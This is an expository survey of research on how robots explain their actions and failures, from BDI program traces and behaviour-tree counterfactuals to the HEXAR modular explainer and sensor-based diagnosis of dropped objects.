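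Winikoff (2017), in *Debugging Agent Programs with “Why?” Questions*, defined the idea precisely and implemented it in software. An action is explained by an earlier point at which the program could have made a different choice that would not have led to the action. Any action has many such points, going back to the start of the run, so the software reports the one nearest the action and lets the programmer ask "why?" again about that answer.

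Suppose the programmer asks why the program did step S. The answer has four parts, and all of them had to hold:

1. The event that triggers the plan containing S occurred.
2. The plan's condition was true at that moment.
3. Every plan higher up the list either had a false condition or had already been tried and failed.
4. Every step before S in the plan succeeded.

Winikoff's example is a simulated robot that fetches coloured blocks from rooms and delivers them in a set order. It delivers a red block and a yellow one, then picks up a blue one, b3. It then drives to another blue block, b2, and tries to pick that up instead of delivering b3. This fails because its gripper is full, so the program falls back on another plan and the robot delivers b3.

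The programmer asks why the robot tried to pick up b2. The software replies that the goal of delivering blocks had come up again and that the condition for the block-fetching plan was met: b2 was blue, blue was the next colour, and the robot was not holding b2. The plan above it in the list applied only when all deliveries were done. The programmer then asks why the robot didn't go to the drop-off point and learns that it did a moment later, so the right plan existed but the wrong one ran first.

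That makes the condition of the fetching plan suspicious. The programmer asks why the program believed it, and the answer points to the moment when the robot put down the yellow block, which made blue the next colour. The rest of the condition already held, because the robot had correctly believed since the start of the run that it wasn't holding b2. The bug is that the condition should have required the robot to be holding no block at all. It checked only for the block the robot was about to fetch, so it was met even though b3 was in the gripper.

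Every answer in this chain is correct, but none identifies the mistake. The programmer has to notice that the condition, though true, was the wrong one to test. Even the root cause is somewhat debatable, because swapping the order of the fetching and delivering plans would also have prevented the failure in this run. Winikoff had not yet tested the software with other programmers, and expected large benefits mainly because Ko and Myers had found large benefits.

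### From the programmer's answer to the user's

Koeman and colleagues took this machinery and aimed it at people who use robots. They demonstrate it on a tutorial program for a robot whose goal is to be holding rubble. When a user asks why the robot performed the action `lift_rubble`, the software goes through these steps:

1. Find the event. The trace has an entry for `lift_rubble`, with the identification number of the intention it belonged to.
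2. Find the rule. The software searches backwards for the most recent entry, under the same number, where the program selected a plan containing `lift_rubble`.
3. List what made the rule fire. This means the beliefs in the plan's condition and the event that triggered the plan, which may be the arrival of a new belief or a new goal.
4. Repeat on request. The user can click on part of the answer, in this example to ask why the robot believed `at(5,5)`.

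The identification numbers are needed because an agent program can switch between tasks. If the robot is partway through another job, the last plan it selected before lifting the rubble may be unrelated to it, and a search without the numbers could give the wrong reason. Winikoff had left this case for later. The trace stays manageable because it stores changes to the program's beliefs, goals and intentions instead of a full copy of the program's state at every step.

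Even so, nobody would want to read the trace raw. In the rubble example, the program makes seven entries merely in taking up its goal and returning to it. The answers for users therefore differ from Winikoff's answers for programmers in several ways:

| | For a programmer | For a user |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps of the plan | The answer explains why each one succeeded | Left out |
| The plan containing the action | Implied | Stated: the program selected a plan that included the action |
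| How far back the answer goes | To the nearest choice, then further with each new question | To the reason for selecting the plan or forming the intention, then further if the user clicks |
| Wording | Logical terms, such as `holding(b2)` | Ordinary phrases, such as "the robot is holding rubble" |

Producing the user's answer takes more than cutting parts of the programmer's answer. Koeman and colleagues thought that users would want to hear that there was a plan, but would not regard "and the parts of the plan before this succeeded" as part of an explanation.

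Koeman and colleagues describe how the software first builds the explanation from the trace and then converts it into English, using a dictionary that pairs each of the program's terms with a phrase. For example, `state(X)` becomes "the robot is in state X". This order is a good safeguard because the conversion can't introduce a reason that the search didn't find. But a person has to write the dictionary for each application, and a careless entry could make a correct explanation false. If the program's term for holding rubble meant only that the gripper had closed, translating it as "the robot is holding rubble" would be wrong whenever the gripper closed on nothing.

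There is little evidence that users find these answers helpful. Koeman and colleagues produced sample explanations for a prototype program that guides a drone between the legs of an oil rig, choosing a route by wind speed, wind direction and tolerance for risk. They showed the explanations to the program's developers, who said they would help the drone's operators. They left getting the operators' own opinion to later work.

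The prototype also can't explain why the robot did *not* do something, although Winikoff's software and the Whyline both can. This gap matters for a button meant for the public, because most of the questions about plans that Krarup and colleagues collected contained a contrast. A user who asks why the robot lifted the rubble may well mean "instead of waiting for me".

### Asking the log

Robots that have no beliefs or goals in their software may still keep detailed logs. In *Interpretability of a Service Robot*, Perera and Veloso (2018) use the logs of the CoBots as the robots' memory. The CoBots are wheeled robots that run errands and escort visitors around a building. They run on ROS, and their logs hold messages from more than 50 topics. Perera and Veloso use two of these, the robot's position and the status of its current task.

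The software turns a question into a calculation on the log. "What was the fastest task you have ever executed?" becomes a search for the shortest duration among all tasks. A question about how long it usually takes to escort people to the laboratory becomes an average over escort tasks with that destination. The software can find the largest or smallest value, the average or the total, and can filter by kind of task, place, people or objects involved, and date. Perera and Veloso tested its language understanding on 133 questions from an online survey. The robot began with no vocabulary and asked users about phrases it couldn't interpret. By the end, it handled about five questions in seven without help or mistakes.

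A user can't judge whether an answer of "42 seconds" is right, so Perera and Veloso have the robot add figures that the user can check. For its shortest task, it reports leaving office O713 at 1:41:01 pm, passing O711 at 1:41:16 and reaching O706 at 1:41:43, so the user can subtract the first time from the last. In another of their examples, the robot reports 14 escort tasks with a total time of 2,163 seconds and an average of 145.50, but 2,163 divided by 14 is 154.5. This is presumably a misprint in the paper, but including the extra figures lets users catch this kind of error. The figures can't reveal an error in the log itself, because they all come from the log.

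According to the same answer, the shortest escort took four seconds, so the visitor can't have got very far. The system can report how long an escort took and how far the robot went, but it has no operation for explaining why. The CoBots' logs may contain the necessary information, since they also record whether the robot's path was blocked. But they don't link one entry to another, which would let someone tell that the task ended *because* the path was blocked and not just around the same time. An agent programming language has fixed rules for what can lead to what, so software can recover these links from the program's trace. Somebody has to infer them from a general log of messages, which has no such rules.

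In *Explaining robot actions*, Lomas, Chevalier and colleagues (2012) describe a system from the aerospace company Lockheed Martin that lets people ask a robot why it moved as it did. When asked "Why did you turn left there?", the robot replies, "I detected a person at the end of the hallway." The difficulty they describe is putting such an answer in human terms when the robot plans with its own mathematical representations.

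*A Robotic World Model Framework Designed to Facilitate Human-robot Communication* (Lomas, Cross and colleagues, 2011), an earlier paper from the same laboratory, shows what the translation involves. Its world model has two levels. The lower level consists of grids that record which cells are free, what objects they contain and what the ground is like. The upper level lists objects such as people, keys and desks, and relations between them such as "near". Small functions convert between the two, so that "near the desk" can become "within 2 metres of the desk's position". In simulation, a robot with this model could tell a firefighter how to reach an extinguisher without giving coordinates.

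"I detected a person" is easier to understand than anything in Koeman's trace, but it leaves out the rule that made the robot turn left when it detected one. Without that rule, the reader can't tell whether the robot turned to avoid the person or to approach them. A delivery robot would probably keep its distance, but the simulated robots of 2011 were searching a burning building for trapped people, so detecting a person was a reason to approach.

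There may also be no single rule to report. The 2011 design uses a common type of planner that gives each cell of the map a penalty and looks for the route with the lowest total penalty, so the choice of route depends on many cells. Establishing that the person caused the turn would require removing the person from the map, planning again and checking whether the robot goes straight on.

### "I perceived it"

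The answers from Winikoff's and Koeman's software are faithful because they come from the program that chose the action. They cite beliefs the program checked and plans it ran. The software doesn't have to work out a likely story afterwards, as a language model does when it writes an explanation from a robot's log.

Even when an answer is faithful in this way, the obvious counterfactual may be false. In Winikoff's program, the robot puts a block down at the drop-off point because the block has the next colour on the list. If the block were the wrong colour, the robot would still put it down, because another plan would take over and make it do so on the spot. The answer correctly identifies what fired, but learning what would have happened otherwise requires looking at the rest of the program.

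The more serious limit is that the chain of answers ends at whatever the program started with or received from its sensors. Under Koeman and colleagues' rules, the final answer is "start" in the first case and "percept" in the second. If the Lockheed Martin robot worked this way, its user could find out that it turned left because it believed a person was ahead, and that it believed this because it had perceived a person. The user couldn't find out why it had perceived one, even if the hallway had been empty.

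A later system, described in Dennis and Oren's *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* (2022), has a human and a robot compare their versions of events until they find where they differ. In the paper's example, a rover has to drive to a waypoint and then to a place where it will drill for a sample. It stops at the waypoint, and the human asks why it didn't go on. They agree that it had reached the waypoint and had the goal of going on. But the human thought the terrain was still safe, while the robot had dropped that belief at step 15. Asked why, the robot replies, "I perceived -safe_terrain at 15", and the dialogue ends. The minus sign means that the belief no longer held.

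Dennis and Oren count this as a success. They prove that if the two sides disagree about an action, some dialogue will lead to a difference in their plans, rule priorities or perceptions. They call this difference the root cause, meaning the source of the disagreement, which may not be the root cause of the failure. If the ground was in fact firm, the fault lies somewhere in the sensing, and the dialogue has only ruled out the plans as the cause. Both sides in their trials were computer programs, including the one labelled "human", and the method assumes that each side applies the rules without error. Dennis and Oren say it needs extending to people who forget things.

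None of these researchers claims to explain perception. Koeman and colleagues define beliefs as information that is "possibly incomplete, possibly incorrect" and focus on the program that makes the high-level decisions. Dennis and Oren treat sensor input as a given list of external events. I think leaving perception out is defensible, provided the user understands that "I perceived a person" doesn't mean there was one. An engineer who traces a mistake to a false perception can then check the camera instead of the plans.

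The chain could go a little further. In the 2011 design by Lomas and colleagues, the robot's perception software supplies several possible labels for each object, with its confidence in each, and the world model can also store where the information came from and when the robot last sensed the object. They concluded from their simulations that the human-readable layer has to include uncertainty, and they had not yet dealt properly with false detections. With this data, the answer about the hallway might add that the label came from the camera and that "coat stand" was a close second. That would help a great deal in deciding whether to believe the answer. It still wouldn't show why the software chose "person", and the explanation of the Tempe crash stopped at the same point.

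One could try to trace the label back through the arithmetic that produced it, as the Whyline would. Tracing worked for the painting program because it led to a readable line of code with the wrong slider in it, but the numbers inside a neural network come with no description of what they represent. Ko and Myers mention that failures in software that uses machine learning are difficult to explain.

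A trace also records only the steps of the program that keeps it. If the robot that stopped for packing tape had chosen its destinations with a belief-and-goal program, pressing the button would have shown the visitor a command to drive to the next office and a good reason for it, but nothing about the safety program's stop.

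## A home robot with a separate explainer for each module

When a robot doesn't bring the coffee, the person who asked for it usually doesn't know whether the planner, the wheels or the speech software failed, and just asks "Why didn't you bring it?" A system that answers for the whole robot therefore has to work out which part was responsible before it can explain why. In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) give each module its own explainer and add a selector that chooses which explainer answers. They tested this on a home robot against a simpler design in which a single language model reads everything.

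### One language model for all the logs

The simpler design is attractive because much of the material already exists. ROS modules write short text messages about their progress, warnings and errors to a shared topic called rosout. Sobrín-Hidalgo, González-Santamarta and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Autonomy*, built a system that answers questions from a robot's logs. Their software package, *explainable_ros*, works roughly like this:

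1. The software listens to rosout and stores the messages.
2. An embedding model turns the messages and the user's question into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software picks the messages closest to the question.
3. A second model sorts those messages by relevance.
4. A language model writes an answer from the question and the best messages.

This technique, retrieval-augmented generation, keeps the prompt short and bases the answer on the robot's own data. An optional program describes the camera image in words every five seconds and adds the description to the log. In the corridor with the packing tape, it would have correctly logged several times that the corridor was empty.

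Nobody has to write rules or a dictionary for each robot. The model accepts any question, and it can combine messages from modules whose programmers never thought about explanation. Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues tried the system on a navigation test from the European Robotics League, a social-robotics competition, and used a questionnaire to have technical users rate the quality of the explanations. These ratings show whether engineers like an explanation, but they may also be high for a fluent false answer.

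The search for relevant messages is a likely weak point. The question "Why didn't you bring the coffee?" has little in common with a message about a battery charger, even if the charger is the cause. Giving the model all the logs avoids this problem, but then the model has to find the cause among many unrelated lines.

### How HEXAR picks an explainer

The HEXAR test used a TIAGo, a wheeled service robot from PAL Robotics. It had four skills: driving between rooms, speaking, asking a person for help, and recommending a pizza from the ingredients available. A task planner turned each request into a sequence of these skills. Each of the five modules (the planner and the four skills) has its own explainer.

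When a user asks a question, the selector goes through two steps:

1. It fetches the last plan, with the status of every skill in it. If the plan was invalid, it picks the planner's explainer. If a skill failed, it picks that skill's explainer.
2. If nothing failed, a language model reads the question and picks the explainer that fits it best.

The chosen explainer then receives the question, the task, the status of each skill and the time period to examine. After a recorded failure, the wording of the question doesn't affect which explainer is chosen, so even "What happened?" goes to the explainer for the module that failed.

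HEXAR subscribes to messages that the modules already publish, so developers can add it without changing the robot's own software. But it can't explain anything the modules don't publish. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) instead proposes routing the system's information through a central belief-desire-intention program with one explainer attached. That would put the reasons for the robot's decisions in one place, but developers would have to build the robot around the central program, and the design has not yet been implemented.

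### Five modules and their explainers

| Module | How the explainer works | Why this suits the module |
|---|---|---|
| Task planner | A language model reads the request, the plan, any errors and the status of each skill | A plan can be wrong in many ways, such as a missing step, and spotting them takes some common sense |
| Navigation | A language model reads the messages from Nav2, without the repetitive ones, and a list of example faults | Nav2 already writes detailed messages about its progress |
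| Asking for help | A search through a causal model finds what would have changed the outcome | The skill has several stages and can fail at any of them |
| Speech | A fixed sentence reports that time ran out before the robot finished speaking | The explainer covers only this fault |
| Pizza recommender | A method called LIME ranks the ingredients by their influence on the recommendation | The user wants to know which ingredient mattered |

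Two of the five explainers are language models themselves, so HEXAR still depends on such models but limits the input each one receives. Love and colleagues chose different techniques partly to show that the framework can accommodate them, which may explain why they used LIME for the pizza recommender. LIME varies a program's inputs and estimates from the changes in its output which inputs matter most, which is useful when nobody can read the program. But the pizza recommender is a small decision tree that reaches its answer through a series of tests on the ingredients, so software could have listed the tests that led to the recommendation.

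### Changing one thing at a time

To get help, the robot has to detect a person, approach them, ask, and wait for them to confirm that the job is done. The explainer for this skill adapts a method from *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025).

A behaviour tree is a tree of conditions and actions that a robot checks repeatedly to choose what to do next. Each check, or tick, starts at the top and passes down the branches from left to right. Every node it reaches returns success, failure or, if it needs more time, "running". Two common kinds of node control the order:

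- A sequence runs its children one after another and stops if one fails.
- A fallback runs its children one after another and stops if one succeeds.

In *Building the Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees* (2021), Han, Giger and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to generate explanations from behavior trees. Their robot collected parts for a gearbox. When a user asked why it was doing something, the software looked further up the tree for a node with a different name and gave that node as the purpose of the current action. To explain a failure, it looked for a fallback node whose earlier children had failed. One such answer was "I could not go pick screw because check if grasped failed."

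Like the answers from belief-and-goal programs, these are faithful. But they mostly name other nodes in the tree, and they can't explain why the robot didn't do something else. The method of Love and colleagues can. They demonstrate it on a small tree whose nodes have letters for names. With invented labels for a home robot, the tree looks like this:

- Fallback: deal with the cup
  - Sequence: get help
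    - Condition: is a person in view?
    - Action: ask the person to put the cup on the tray
  - Action: go back to the user

Suppose the detector finds nobody. The fallback runs the sequence, which runs the condition. The condition fails, so the sequence fails too. The fallback then runs its second child, and the robot goes back to the user, who asks, "Why didn't you ask anyone?"

The method requires this to be phrased as a contrastive question, why(A, B), where A is "the asking action did not run" and B is "the asking action ran".

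The software builds a causal model, which is a network of variables with a rule for computing each one from those that influence it. For every node i, the variable Eᵢ records whether the node ran and rᵢ records what it returned. Action nodes also have a variable for the action they chose. The shape of the tree determines several rules:

- The first child runs whenever its parent runs.
- Any later child of a sequence runs only if the child to its left returned success.
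- Any later child of a fallback runs only if the child to its left returned failure.

A developer adds variables that describe the surroundings, such as whether a person is in view, and lists which variables each node reads or changes. If a variable can change during a tick, the model includes a separate copy for each stage.

To answer the question, the software restores the values recorded at the time. It then changes the variables that could have influenced the asking action, one at a time. Each change overrides the variable's usual causes, and the software recomputes everything that depends on that variable.

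| Change | What follows | Does the robot ask? |
|---|---|---|
| The fallback does not run | Nothing below it runs | No |
| The sequence does not run | Neither of its children runs | No |
| The condition does not run | It returns no success, so the sequence can't continue | No |
| The condition returns success | The sequence moves on to the asking action | Yes |
| A person is in view | The condition succeeds and the sequence moves on | Yes |

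The last two changes produce the expected action, so the software returns both as counterfactual explanations. The more useful one is that the robot would have asked if a person had been in view. The user can then ask why no person was in view, and the software can search earlier ticks for a reason if the model contains one.

If no single change works, the software tries pairs of changes, then groups of three, up to a set limit. For example, if the condition required a person to be both nearby and facing the robot, and the only person was far away and facing elsewhere, the explanation would have to include both facts. A model with 177 variables and one alternative value for each has 177 single changes but 15,576 pairs, so the software stops at the smallest number of changes that gives an answer.

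Unlike Winikoff's debugging software, this method also recomputes the other branches, so it rejects a change if the robot would have acted the same way without it.

However, the answer is guaranteed to be true only of the model. If a developer forgets to list something that a node reads, the search can't identify it as a cause. The method also assumes that the same inputs always give the same result, which may not hold for a robot with noisy sensors.

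To test the method, Love and colleagues ran a program twice, changed one starting value for the second run, and asked why the robot's behaviour had changed. An answer counted as correct if it included the altered value. The altered value made a difference in 687 of 1,800 comparisons with randomly generated trees, and the method identified it in all 687. The method also identified the altered value in all 196 comparisons that showed a difference in a simulated memory exercise, where a robot shows a user a sequence of items to repeat.

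In the memory exercise, two language models received the same information. The smaller model, phi4, found the altered value in 6% or 20% of its answers, depending on the prompt. The larger one, a version of DeepSeek-R1, found it in 45% or 53%. Both models cited variables that didn't exist. Some names were slightly wrong, such as "UserEngagementLevel" for "UserEngagement", but others, such as "SequenceEffectiveness", corresponded to nothing in the program.

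The search checks every candidate against the same rules that produced the behaviour, which makes its perfect score less surprising. In the memory exercise, it also returned almost ten explanations on average, and as many as 37, while one of the prompts allowed the language models only one reason. But phi4 also did badly on a fairer measure, the share of its reasons that named a variable that could have changed the outcome. That share was only 4% or 22%, depending on the prompt.

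This skill runs on a state machine, a program that moves between named stages, so the researchers had to adapt the tree method. When the skill fails, the search looks for changes that would have let it succeed. For this skill, HEXAR uses the language model phi4 only to put the search results into everyday language. Unlike the fixed dictionary in Koeman and colleagues' prototype, a language model could add a reason that the search didn't find.

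### 180 questions in a studio apartment

For the HEXAR test, Love and colleagues chose 20 situations, using categories from an earlier study of when people want explanations from a robot. Four concerned planning, six navigation, eight asking for help, one speech and one the pizza recommender. Most involved faults or poor performance, but two involved normal behaviour that a user might still question.

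The researchers brought about these situations deliberately. They put obstacles in the robot's way, shortened the time allowed for speaking and inserted bad plans. They ran each situation with three different instructions, which gave 60 recorded runs in a studio apartment, and asked three questions about each run. Some questions were as vague as "What happened?" and others mentioned the task or the problem. This produced 180 answers for each of three methods:

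- HEXAR chose one explainer to answer.
- A single language model read all the logs and settings that HEXAR used.
- A merged version ran all five explainers and had a language model combine their answers.

Every language model in the test was phi4.

| | HEXAR | Single model | All explainers merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the root cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Included a false statement | 7% | 28% | 32% |
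| Named the root cause with nothing false | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Mean time to answer | 1.7 seconds | 7.9 seconds | 10.1 seconds |

The single model and the merged version gave almost the same share of fully correct answers, but their errors differed. About a quarter of the merged version's answers named the right cause but added something false, compared with about 7% of the single model's. The single model's more common error was missing the cause.

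In one situation the robot couldn't drive because it was plugged into its charger. HEXAR answered, "I couldn't navigate because the robot is charging, which disables autonomous navigation." The merged answer also cited the charger, but incorrectly added that the robot's plan left out fetching the coffee from the kitchen before going to the living room.

The merged version had queried the planner's explainer about a failure unrelated to planning, and the explainer reported a planning error that hadn't occurred. The model that combined the answers was instructed to select only relevant information, but a planning error would have been relevant to the undelivered coffee if it had been real. Love and colleagues report that made-up planning problems caused most of the merged version's poor results. A developer who believed the charging answer would look for a bug in a planner that was working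 properly.

HEXAR doesn't run the planner's explainer when another module has failed, because that explainer can invent problems. HEXAR doesn't make the explainer any less prone to this, so it depends heavily on the selector, which picked the right explainer 179 times out of 180.

The one mistake involved delivering a book to the living room. The planner had left out the drive there, and the user asked, "Why didn't you go to the living room?" Apparently no skill had failed and the selector had not detected that the plan was invalid, so the language model had to choose an explainer. It chose the one for navigation, presumably because the question was about going somewhere. But navigation had never received a command to go to the living room, and the explainer replied that it didn't have enough information. This failure is fairly harmless because it doesn't lead anyone to investigate the wrong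 fault.

The single model did about as well as HEXAR on navigation and planning, where HEXAR's explainers are also language models, and on the simple speech and pizza questions. It did poorly on questions about asking for help, which HEXAR handled with a causal search. Much of HEXAR's advantage probably comes from that one explainer, so it would probably shrink on a robot that rarely asked for help.

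### Faults that somebody expected

The researchers caused the faults, so they knew each root cause and could mark the answers right or wrong. But a test with one intended cause per situation also suits a system that picks one explainer. If a robot had both a bad plan and a faulty speech module, this version of HEXAR would explain only one.

The module that reports a failure may also not be the one that caused it. If a robot has misjudged its position, it may never reach the person it needs to ask, and the asking skill will report the failure. HEXAR's design lets one explainer call another to trace a chain of causes, but the five modules tested had few such links.

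The explainers had also been prepared for many of the faults in the test. The speech explainer recognises one fault, which was the only speech situation tested. The navigation explainer's prompt listed examples of problems that the logs could reveal. If someone unplugged the robot's loudspeaker, the speech skill would presumably still finish on time, and its explainer would have nothing to report. The 97% therefore applies to faults that somebody had anticipated. The single model might do better on unforeseen faults, since it doesn't need explainers prepared in advance.

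The 180 answers are also weaker evidence than they seem, because nine came from each situation, and an explainer that can't handle one situation may get all nine wrong. They also all come from one robot with five modules.

Three co-authors marked the answers without being told which method had produced each one. They disagreed on only about 1% of the judgements, which suggests that most answers were clearly right or wrong. But they may sometimes have guessed the method, because an answer that includes both the charger and the plan as causes looks like a merged one.

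The biggest doubt concerns the language model, phi4, which is far behind the best models of 2026. With 14 billion parameters, it is small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card. A stronger model would probably do better with all the logs, as the larger model did in the memory exercise, but it could still have trouble tracing a fault from one module to another. *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026) tested nine language models on 1,230 questions about three ROS 2 systems. The models could answer accurately, but they repeatedly made mistakes about how the parts of a system communicate. The questions covered software design, not failures, so the results are only weak evidence about tracing faults.

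HEXAR would benefit from a better model too, since its selector and several of its explainers use one. Love and colleagues leave comparing models and extending HEXAR to help the robot recover to later work. Other researchers already have AI agents that both explain and repair faults. The result is good evidence that a small model on a home robot should be given only the information relevant to the question, but it is still unclear whether this is necessary for a much stronger model.

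### Facts from a knowledge base

A language model can invent details even when it is given the right logs. Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026), in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, try to prevent this by establishing the facts before using the language model. Their software stores the facts in an ontology, a formal description of things and the relations between them, and applies logical rules to draw conclusions, which the language model only has to rewrite.

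The researchers tried this with a robot arm and a person who together inspected trays of 12 metal cases for solid-state drives. If the robot was unsure about a case, it left that case for the person. From recordings of 18 runs, they extracted the number of inspections, the total time, and how often the robot was unsure, which they treated as the cost of the run.

The software then uses the rules to compare the runs in pairs and find, for example, that one had a lower cost than the other. It also finds the typical range for each measure, which is the shortest range that contains at least 68% of the values, or 13 out of 18. A run is typical only if its time, cost and number of inspections all fall within their typical ranges.

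The resulting text is accurate but barely readable, with phrases such as "is cheaper plan than and is shorter plan than". A language model with 20 billion parameters then rewrites it, instructed to shorten and simplify it while keeping the meaning. Across all 153 pairs of runs, the most detailed texts shrank from an average of 1,789 words to 132.

To check that the rewrite kept the meaning, Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. The average similarity was between 0.71 and 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the level of detail. But this measure ignores word order, so a rewrite that swapped the two runs throughout would get the same score. The HEXAR test was better in this respect because people looked for false statements. A program could also check each claim in the rewritten text against the knowledge base, because it stores facts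 as separate statements. This would be much harder with ordinary log messages.

Such a check would only catch errors that the language model introduced. In the paper's example, one run has 18 inspections and a cost of 3. If the robot was unsure three times about a tray of 12 cases, there should have been 15 inspections, unless the person rechecked some cases without being asked. The numbers may be an illustration, but the language model repeats both without comment, as its instructions require.

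The software also compares runs without diagnosing them, so it can report that a run was unusually slow and that the robot was unsure three times, but not what made the robot unsure. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues suggest that their knowledge base could become one module in a larger explanation system. In a robot like the TIAGo, the knowledge base could tell the user that a delivery took longer than usual, and the navigation explainer could then look for the obstacle.

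## A dropped object: which sensor recorded the cause

The explainers on the TIAGo worked largely from messages the robot's own programs had written. When a robot drops something, there may be no such message. If the gripper closes and the arm rises as commanded but the object slides out on the way, no program has an error to report. Explaining the drop then has to start from the raw sensor data, meaning images, sound, and the forces and positions measured in the robot's body.

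Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, gave this job to the language model GPT-4. Their software first turns the recording into text:

1. It detects the objects in each camera image and works out simple relations between them, such as "pot is inside robot gripper".
2. It compares each sound with a list of labels and keeps the closest one, such as "something drops".
3. It writes a time-stamped entry whenever something changes or the robot finishes a step of its plan.
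4. GPT-4 checks the steps in order. When it finds one that failed, it reads the earlier entries and names the cause.

In one example, a simulated robot has to boil water. It picks up a full pot at 34 seconds. The entry for 36 seconds records an empty gripper and the sound of something dropping. At 44 seconds the robot tries to put the pot on the stove, and GPT-4 explains that the attempt failed because the robot had dropped the pot eight seconds earlier.

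When the plan was correct but the robot failed to carry it out, human judges accepted 88.4% of the explanations in simulation, where the software received perfect object detection. On a real arm, they accepted 68.8%, or 50.0% when the software ignored sound. These percentages are consistent with 16 real cases, which would mean the judges accepted 11 explanations with sound and 8 without it.

"The robot dropped the pot" explains why the stove is empty, but not why the pot fell. The pot may have been too heavy, too slippery or too loosely held. The text covers only objects, their states and their positions, so it doesn't show which. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their method less effective for failures of low-level control.

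A year later, Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024) trained a vision-language model, AHA, specifically to explain failures. They needed many failures with known causes, so they took successful demonstrations in a simulator and spoiled each one in one of seven ways, such as shifting the hand sideways or sending it to the wrong object. This produced 49,000 image-question pairs. The only sensor data the model receives is camera images. It correctly told success from failure 70% of the time on new tasks spoiled in the same ways, and 64% of the time on real failures from Liu and colleagues' collection.

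One of the seven ways is "slip", which the software produces by opening the gripper shortly after it has closed. A camera can record the gripper opening, but it is much less likely to show that an object was heavy or smooth, and neither weight nor smoothness caused any of these slips.

Both systems assume that their input data contain the cause. When one gives a wrong explanation, either the model was too weak to find the cause or the data didn't contain it, and an accuracy score doesn't show which.

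### Three reasons for the same drop

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, tested the assumption. Nobody knows for certain why a real object slipped, so they created failures in the LIBERO simulator, where a robot arm picks up a named object and carries it somewhere. They used a scripted controller that succeeded in at least 95% of undisturbed attempts. Then they introduced one cause of failure at a time and kept the attempts that failed, 2,200 for each cause.

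| Kind of failure | Causes introduced |
|---|---|
| Grasp: the object leaves the gripper during the lift | Weak grip, heavy object, slippery surface |
| Detection: the robot can't find the object | Object 40–95% hidden, object absent, name the robot doesn't know, dim light |
| Placement: the robot can't put the object down | Container closed, nearly full, out of reach |

The three grasp failures look alike because each breaks the same condition. Two fingers can hold an object as long as 2μN ≥ W, where N is the force with which each finger presses, μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and object, and W is the object's weight (plus a little more while the arm speeds up). Suppose the object weighs 3 newtons, each finger presses with 10 newtons and μ is 0.3. The grip can hold up to 6 newtons, so the object doesn't slip. It slips if its weight triples to 9 newtons, if each finger presses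 with only 4 newtons (the grip then holds 2.4), or if μ drops to 0.1 (the grip then holds 2).

In all three cases a camera shows an object sliding out of closed fingers. But a sensor in the gripper can measure how hard the fingers press, and one in the wrist can measure the load. If both readings are normal and the object slips anyway, the surface is the likely cause.

### Checking the scores

To find out how much a sensor reveals about the cause, Pathak and Krishna trained a small classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to identify the cause from that sensor's data alone. Success on new cases shows that the data contain information about the cause. Failure is less conclusive, because a better classifier might succeed. For the pictures of grasp failures, they therefore tried five designs, most more capable than the last, and reported the level at which the scores stopped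 rising.

A classifier can also score well for a bad reason, by picking up some accident of how the researchers made the data. Pathak and Krishna accepted a score only if it survived three checks:

- **Shuffle:** they scrambled the labels and trained the classifier again. Its score had to fall to the level of guessing, or the answer was leaking in somewhere.
- **Transfer:** they tested it on camera angles and scene appearances that it had not seen in training. It could lose at most a quarter of its lead over guessing.
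- **Separation:** they took training and test cases from different simulation runs, so that near-copies could not appear in both.

"Guessing" here means always naming the commonest cause. The scores are shares of correct answers:

| Failure | Data | Score | Guessing | Score from new camera angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | Force data | 0.986 | 0.347 | Not applicable |
| Grasp | Images, best classifier | 0.545 | 0.347 | 0.506 |
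| Detection | Images | 0.910 | 0.315 | 0.813 |
| Placement | Images | 0.998 | 0.397 | 0.605 |

Pathak and Krishna rejected the placement score, although it was the highest of all, because the classifier did much worse from new camera angles. It lost about 65% of its lead over guessing, whereas the detection classifier lost 16%. Without this transfer check, placement would have seemed the easiest failure to diagnose from images. One of the placement causes moves the container, so the classifier had learned to use the container's position in the picture, which changes with the camera angle. That position is relevant, since a container out of reach really is in a different place. But the robot needs to know how far away the container is, and the position in the picture gives the distance only if the camera stays where it was.

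Pathak and Krishna accept that the force classifier also detects what the researchers did to the simulation, since every correct diagnosis in such a test must do so. They ask whether it works through sensors that a real robot has and whether it still works when conditions change. The classifier scored at least 0.95 when they trained it on mild disturbances and tested it on severe ones, or the other way round. It scored 0.97 when they matched the size of the disturbances so that severity could not reveal the cause. This is convincing evidence about the simulator, and Pathak and Krishna propose repeating the test on real hardware next.

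The 0.545 for images deserves more caution. The paper reports that every image classifier except the simplest passed the checks, but by its own rule only two of the five did, including the one that scored 0.545. More importantly, the researchers chose grasp causes that the simulator never draws and detection causes that it mostly draws, so images would inevitably do better on detection. They acknowledge this and add that real cameras may catch cues missing from the simulation, such as an arm sagging under a heavy load. A real camera might therefore score higher.

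### Six models look at the pictures

Pathak and Krishna then tested six open vision-language models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. For each failed attempt, they gave every model eight pictures and a list of possible causes, with "cannot be determined" as another option. The test included 35 grasp failures and 36 detection failures.

On the grasp failures, no model got more than 12 right from pictures, while always naming the most common cause would have got 14. On the detection failures, the best model got 7 right, while guessing would have got 11. A small classifier had scored 0.91 on those failures. When Pathak and Krishna removed the "cannot be determined" option, Pixtral got 15 detection failures right and Cosmos3-Nano got 14. These two results are exceptions to their conclusion that accuracy from pictures never rose above guessing, though with so few cases they could easily be luck.

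At first, three models chose "cannot be determined" almost every time, while three others seemed more inclined to name a cause. The researchers then moved that option from the bottom of the list to the top. Qwen2.5-VL had chosen it for every grasp failure, but now chose it for only 3–6% of them, depending on the wording. In 33 of the 35 cases, it picked whichever option came second. Its earlier answers therefore reflected the layout of the question rather than good judgement.

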